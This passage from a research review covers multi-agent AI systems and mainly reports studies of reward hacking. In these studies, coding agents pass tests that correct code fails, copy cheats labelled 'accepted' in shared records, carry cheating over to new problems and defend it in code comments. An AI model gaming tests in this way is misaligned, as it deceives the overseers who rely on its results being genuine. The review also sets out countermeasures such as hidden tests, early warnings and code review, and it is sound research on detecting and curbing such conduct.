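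Au and colleagues ran each program 90 times, ten times on each of nine prediction contests, with two hours per run. In AIDE, repeated encounters with known bugs fell from 46% to 7.8%. The number of runs that would have placed in the top 10% of human entrants rose from 22 to 38 for AIDE and from 18 to 29 for ML-Master. Sharing may not explain the whole gain, because the researchers also made the programs abandon branches that ran out of time. A list of faulty commands saves work while leaving each branch free to choose its own method.

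Another approach is to choose which findings to share. *Learning to Share* (Fioresi, Kulkarni et al., 2026) runs several teams of agents in parallel on the same question, with a common memory. After each step, a small language model decides whether to store the result. Other teams see a one-line summary of each stored result and can open the full text. Training rewarded the model when the final answer was correct and when a team used a result the model had stored, and penalized it for storing too readily.

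On two benchmarks of long tasks that require web searches and other tools, teams with this memory were much faster than parallel teams without one, and their answers were as good or better. A memory without this selection did not bring similar gains. The memory was meant to prevent duplicated work, so faster answers don't show that the teams kept a wider range of ideas.

Wen and colleagues found in preliminary trials that agents did best when the system copied all findings into each agent's files, which the agent could browse freely. Keyword searches of a database worked less well, because agents could search only for things they already had in mind. Agents may therefore be able to select findings as well as a separate model could, provided that they don't have to read everything.

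FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which use language models to write new programs based on earlier ones in a database, take a third approach. *Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) notes that both systems divide their programs into separate populations to keep the search diverse. A program that does well in one population can't immediately displace the programs in all the others. AlphaEvolve also uses a method called MAP-Elites, which collects good solutions of different kinds instead of keeping only the highest-scoring ones.

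Wen and colleagues point out that if a search protects variety with rules based only on scores, it may abandon a whole direction because one experiment failed for a technical reason. An agent that reads the experiment's log might find the fault, fix it and discover that the idea was good.

### Showing agents where the crowd is

Zhang and colleagues built Agora, a system that lets every agent see everything but also shows which ideas are crowded. Agora stores each result, failure or untested idea in a history kept by Git, a program that tracks versions of files. Each entry links to the earlier work it builds on.

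In a run of nearly 12 days, 13 agents made 1,703 contributions. Their task was to set the weights of a new language model using 141 existing models, without training the new one. Their score, again in bits per byte, fell from 3.39 with random weights to 1.899. A trained model of similar size scores about 1.0.

The agents built heavily on one another's work. The best entry descended from contributions by 15 accounts, and 115 of the 144 links in its ancestry connected different accounts. Eight agents on one machine could also see which programs the others were running. Several used this to choose their next experiment, although nobody had intended it as a way to share information.

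But the search narrowed early. The first 18 scored contributions produced about 98% of the total improvement, and the other 1,106 produced the rest. After five days, more than a third of all activity belonged to one group of similar ideas. That share depends on how similar two descriptions must be to count as one idea. With the system's stricter default setting, the largest group would have held about 8% of the activity.

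Zhang and colleagues then added a summary of crowded and neglected ideas, along with recommendations for what to try next. The system ranks each earlier contribution by

U = 100Q + C√[ln(N + 1) / (n + 1)] + 100D / √(1 + r)

Q is the contribution's rank by score, from 0 to 1. N is the number of follow-up contributions in the whole project, n is the number that build on this one, and r is the number of other contributions with nearly the same description. C and D set how much weight neglected and unusual ideas receive.

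Suppose N = 1,000, C = 15 and D = 0.5. The top result, with 99 follow-ups and 99 near-duplicates, gets 100 + 4 + 5 = 109 points. A result with a middling score but no follow-ups or near-duplicates gets 50 + 39 + 50 = 139, so the system recommends it first. The second term resembles the UCB bonus in the bandit games.

On the same day, the researchers told eight of the agents to read the new summary first and to prefer neglected ideas if the largest group held more than 30% of activity. The next day, 86% of these agents' descriptions mentioned the new features, up from less than 1%. Within hours of the change, one agent improved a part of the model that the others had largely ignored, and another added this improvement to the leading entry and set a new best score.

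The best score improved only slightly, from about 1.904 before the change to 1.899 at the end, a reduction of less than 0.3%. Because the summary and the new instructions were introduced together, Zhang and colleagues cannot tell which changed the agents' behavior. They also had no comparison group with the same budget. A fair test would copy the history at the moment of the change and let two separate teams continue from it, only one with the new features.

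## Cheating copied from a shared work record

The research teams relied on automatic scores to tell good methods from bad ones, but an agent can sometimes get a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. This is called reward hacking. If the team's shared record shows the cheat as a success, other agents may copy it as they would a good idea.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments, each with its design and predictions fixed in writing before it began. The experiments involved 20,111 agents from six models, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About 80% ran gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model.

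### Tests that correct code fails

The programming problems came from the benchmark *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). In each problem, one test that agents can see expects a wrong answer. Correct code fails that test, so code that passes every test almost certainly breaks the rules. Vaid's instructions told agents not to game the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that fails the faulty test, or report the test.

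Instructions like these can greatly reduce cheating. On one set of problems, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain any flawed test instead of working around it. But a simple request not to cheat may not be enough. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists a case in which the cheating rate was 80% both with and without the words "Please do not cheat".

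In the team experiments, agents could open a file showing the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. Most versions of this file labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. On these problems, a correct program was therefore always labeled "rejected", and a successful cheat was labeled "accepted".

### Where the first cheats came from

When gpt-5.6-luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds, and 33% cheated in the first round (133 of 408). The shared work record was still empty, so these agents could not have copied anyone.

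A further experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that a submission is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents that received this sentence but worked alone, 30 cheated (44%), compared with 4 of 68 agents (6%) that had a team and an empty record but not the sentence. The sentence gave agents a reason to care more about the tests than about the rule, although Vaid describes the first cheats as spontaneous. Many copies of one model reacted to the sentence in the same way, so this is a case of same-model agreement.

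Other models also seem to respond to what they think a check will catch. *Why do models task game* describes experiments in which beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability affected how often DeepSeek v4 Pro passed off unfinished work as complete.

### The effect of one accepted cheat

In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison is only observational. Whether an agent saw a cheat depended on what its teammates had done with the same problem, and some problems may prompt more cheating than others. That would help explain why only 4% cheated after seeing honest work, when 33% had cheated with an empty record.

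Vaid's experiments with planted records are better evidence because Vaid chose what each agent saw and used the same problems in every condition. The agents were copies of one model with no earlier history, so this setup works much like random assignment. The table shows how often agents cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
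|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

One planted cheat raised gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate by 52 percentage points, much less than the 90-point gap in the live teams. The first cheat had a far larger effect than the next two, so the agents were not just following a majority.

All five OpenAI models and two small open models cheated more when the shared record showed an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic describes the model as much less likely than other recent models to act outside its boundaries, and adds that the company's alignment tests now include impossible tasks. The model's good behavior in this study may therefore not extend to violations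 less like those Anthropic tests for.

### Permission or a working method

Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they infer that the group tolerates cheating, or because they learn from it how to pass a test that correct code fails. To separate these two main explanations, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed the text around it. Each row of the table compares gpt-5.6-luna agents that saw the ordinary accepted record with agents that saw an edited one.

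| Change to the record | Cheated, ordinary record | Cheated, edited record |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the sentence about acceptance | 96% | 81% |
| Removed the labels | 96% | 88% |
| Added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater | 96% | 68% |
| Added that the test was known to be faulty | 95% | 81% |

Agents cheated less when approval was missing or withdrawn, so approval evidently matters. The audit line is the strongest evidence, since the method still passed the tests. But the line also mentioned a penalty, so some agents may have been avoiding the risk of a penalty. A "rejected" label is harder to interpret because a rejection in this system normally meant that code had failed the tests. Agents could have taken the label to mean that the cheat did not work, although they could run the tests themselves to find out.

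The note about the faulty test had a larger effect on other models. With the note, gpt-4.1's cheating rate fell from 86% to 44%, and gpt-5.6-terra's fell from 61% to 32%. Without the note, some agents may have taken the acceptance as a sign that the test's expected answer was right after all.

Agents often mentioned acceptance in their written reasoning, and one wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Such statements are weak evidence of what caused the copying. Vaid also trained a probe, a simple detector applied to a model's internal activity, to recognize when Llama-3.1-8B had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49 and an unlabeled one 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so the label may have added little.

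The method explanation also has strong support. When the record had neither labels nor the sentence about acceptance, 54 of 84 agents (64%) still cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. In a separate experiment, 6% of agents cheated with an empty record and no such sentence. Comparing the two is imprecise, but it suggests that most of the increase came from seeing the cheat rather than from its approval. But an unlabeled cheat also shows that a teammate was willing to break the rule, which may make cheating seem normal.

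In another test, an AI reviewer replaced the automatic labels. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the record still showed other agents how to cheat. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 (34%) cheated themselves. The test had no comparison group of agents that saw no cheat, so it is unclear how many would have cheated anyway.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models recommend suppliers under an environmental regulation. Suppliers that met its standard cost nearly twice as much as the others. Agents needed no special method to break the rule, so news about other companies could change only their view of what was acceptable or risky. News that another company had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance in just two models. News of a fine had a larger effect, raising Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92% when enforcement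 was weak. A manager's explicit permission to choose any supplier reduced compliance to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and enforcement level.

For most of these models, an unpunished violation did not by itself encourage another, but explicit approval often did. In Vaid's experiments, an accepted cheat provided both approval and a method, which may be why it was so effective.

### Cheating again on a new problem

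Vaid gave all the agents the same first problem, but the record contained an accepted cheat for some and was empty for the others. All of them then received a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen the cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of the others. The comparison was controlled, so the earlier exposure caused the difference.

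The effect mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In that case, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32% if it had not. The carry-over came mainly from the conversation, which contained the cheat the agent had seen and often one it had written itself. Starting a new conversation for each task might prevent much of it.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a similar pattern in three models that played ten word-guessing games in a row and remembered the earlier ones. A model often needed several games to discover that it could cheat, but after cheating once, it almost always cheated again. This result is observational, and the same cheat remained available in every game. Vaid's agents had to write a new cheat for a new problem, so they had learned something more general, which could have been either the idea behind the method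 or the belief that cheating was acceptable.

### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to study how cheating spreads in a larger group. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted correct code. The other 191 were free to choose whether to cheat.

In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

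The planted agent can't explain most of the early cheating. In the first round, 11% of the free agents cheated, or about 21 per network, but only six agents could see the planted cheat. Vaid noticed that some agents cheated before any of their neighbors had, and ran another experiment to find out why. Agents that saw an empty record almost never cheated, whether their team had 7 members or 256. When agents could see that six honest teammates' code had failed, 14% cheated. Seeing others fail apparently makes some agents look for another way to pass, even if nobody has shown them one.

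The difference between 44% and 2% is also observational, because each agent's exposure depended on what its neighbors chose to do. Neighboring agents may have cheated for shared reasons, such as seeing the same failures. The experiment had no comparison networks without a planted cheater, so it doesn't show how much of the growth that agent caused.

The problem mattered a great deal, since all the cheating occurred on one problem, while all 3,055 submissions on a second followed the rule. The counts imply that four of the 12 networks worked on the second problem, so cheating spread in only eight. If the 2% figure covers both problems, including the second makes the contrast with 44% look larger.

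Vaid did control the shape of each network. Cheating reached 34% when links were random and 26% when an agent's neighbors were also linked to one another. This fits the idea that a behavior spreads further through random links, but the experiment had too few networks to establish a difference this small.

### Warnings before and after acceptance

Honest agents could reduce cheating by posting a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. In the experiment without labels, one such message cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat left the number almost unchanged, at 53.

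A second warning reduced cheating further. When the record was unlabeled and one of the six teammates in it had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Warnings were much less effective when the record labeled the cheat "accepted". After the same warning, 82% of agents cheated if the cheat was labeled accepted and 20% if it was unlabeled. This difference is some of the best evidence for the permission explanation. In the urn game, one public draw can end a cascade, but here the agents that read the warning also saw a label showing that the system had accepted the cheat anyway.

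Where a warning appears may also matter. In one experiment, the record included an honest agent's explanation of why it had stopped, placed above its code, and 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 without the explanation. The record also labeled the cheat as accepted, so this result alone doesn't show that warnings work better in chat.

In the networks, warnings from the honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent. This comparison is experimental because Vaid assigned the warnings, but it appears to rest on only four networks of each kind, and each network counts as a single observation.

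Early warnings also worked in *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that agents persuade one another to adopt and pass on. The ideas did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about them beforehand.

Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the code is accepted. Hidden tests would help only if they were correct, since a faulty one would also reject honest work. Removing rejected cheats from the record is another option, but Vaid did not test it.

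### A different ranking of models

Vaid's results come from one kind of task, a programming problem with a single faulty test, and in most of the experiments the researcher planted the first cheat. The results therefore don't show how often a first cheat appears in ordinary work. Newer models may also cheat less often. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

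The contrast between Claude Opus 5.5 and the OpenAI models is especially uncertain, because another study found nearly the opposite with earlier models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they learned to cheat, then showed those models' code to other agents as examples. The examples came from different problems than the ones the agents were given, which they could pass honestly. The table shows how often an agent's first submission was a cheat after reading three to ten examples.

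| Model | Examples from the first small model | Examples from the second |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52–85% | 15–19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15–17% | 8–12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69–77% | 15–28% |
| GPT-5.5 | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The two studies tested different versions of each company's models, and Claude Opus 5 copied much less than Claude Opus 4.7 when it saw the first model's examples. The type of cheat also made a large difference. A low copying rate can mean that a model is unwilling to cheat, but Hu and colleagues point out that the model may instead have failed to recognize or reproduce the method. That is unlikely for Claude Opus 5.5, which identified the faulty test every time.

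After seeing the first model's examples, GPT-5.5 also cheated while revising its code, on 15–25% of the problems it had failed at first. A test that counts only first submissions would miss this cheating.

### When honest solutions crowd out cheats

In some of Hu and colleagues' experiments, each agent's passing programs became the examples for the next agent. Their analysis shows when cheating should grow along such a chain. Suppose a small share x of the examples are cheats and each agent reads k of them. The chance that it sees a cheat is about kx. If it does, it cheats successfully with probability θ, and if it sees only honest examples, it solves the problem honestly with probability u. The share of cheats among the programs passed to the next agent is then about

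x × kθ / u

Cheating grows if kθ/u is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, the ratio is 0.63 when agents solve 80% of problems honestly (u = 0.8) and 1.67 when they solve 30% (u = 0.3). Fewer honest programs pass on hard problems, so cheats make up more of what the next agent reads. Vaid's problems are an extreme case because no correct program could pass and every accepted example was a cheat.

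The experiments broadly fit this pattern. Across all problems, honest solutions usually diluted the cheats, but on hard ones agents in some chains kept cheating after the original source had left. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, cheating increased, and the agents defended it in code comments more often and more persuasively. Cheats also spread through shared memory and through written plans that other agents carried out.

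Code review reduced the number of cheats that reached the final output, whether agents checked their own work or a separate model did. But most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the automated check. The strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.
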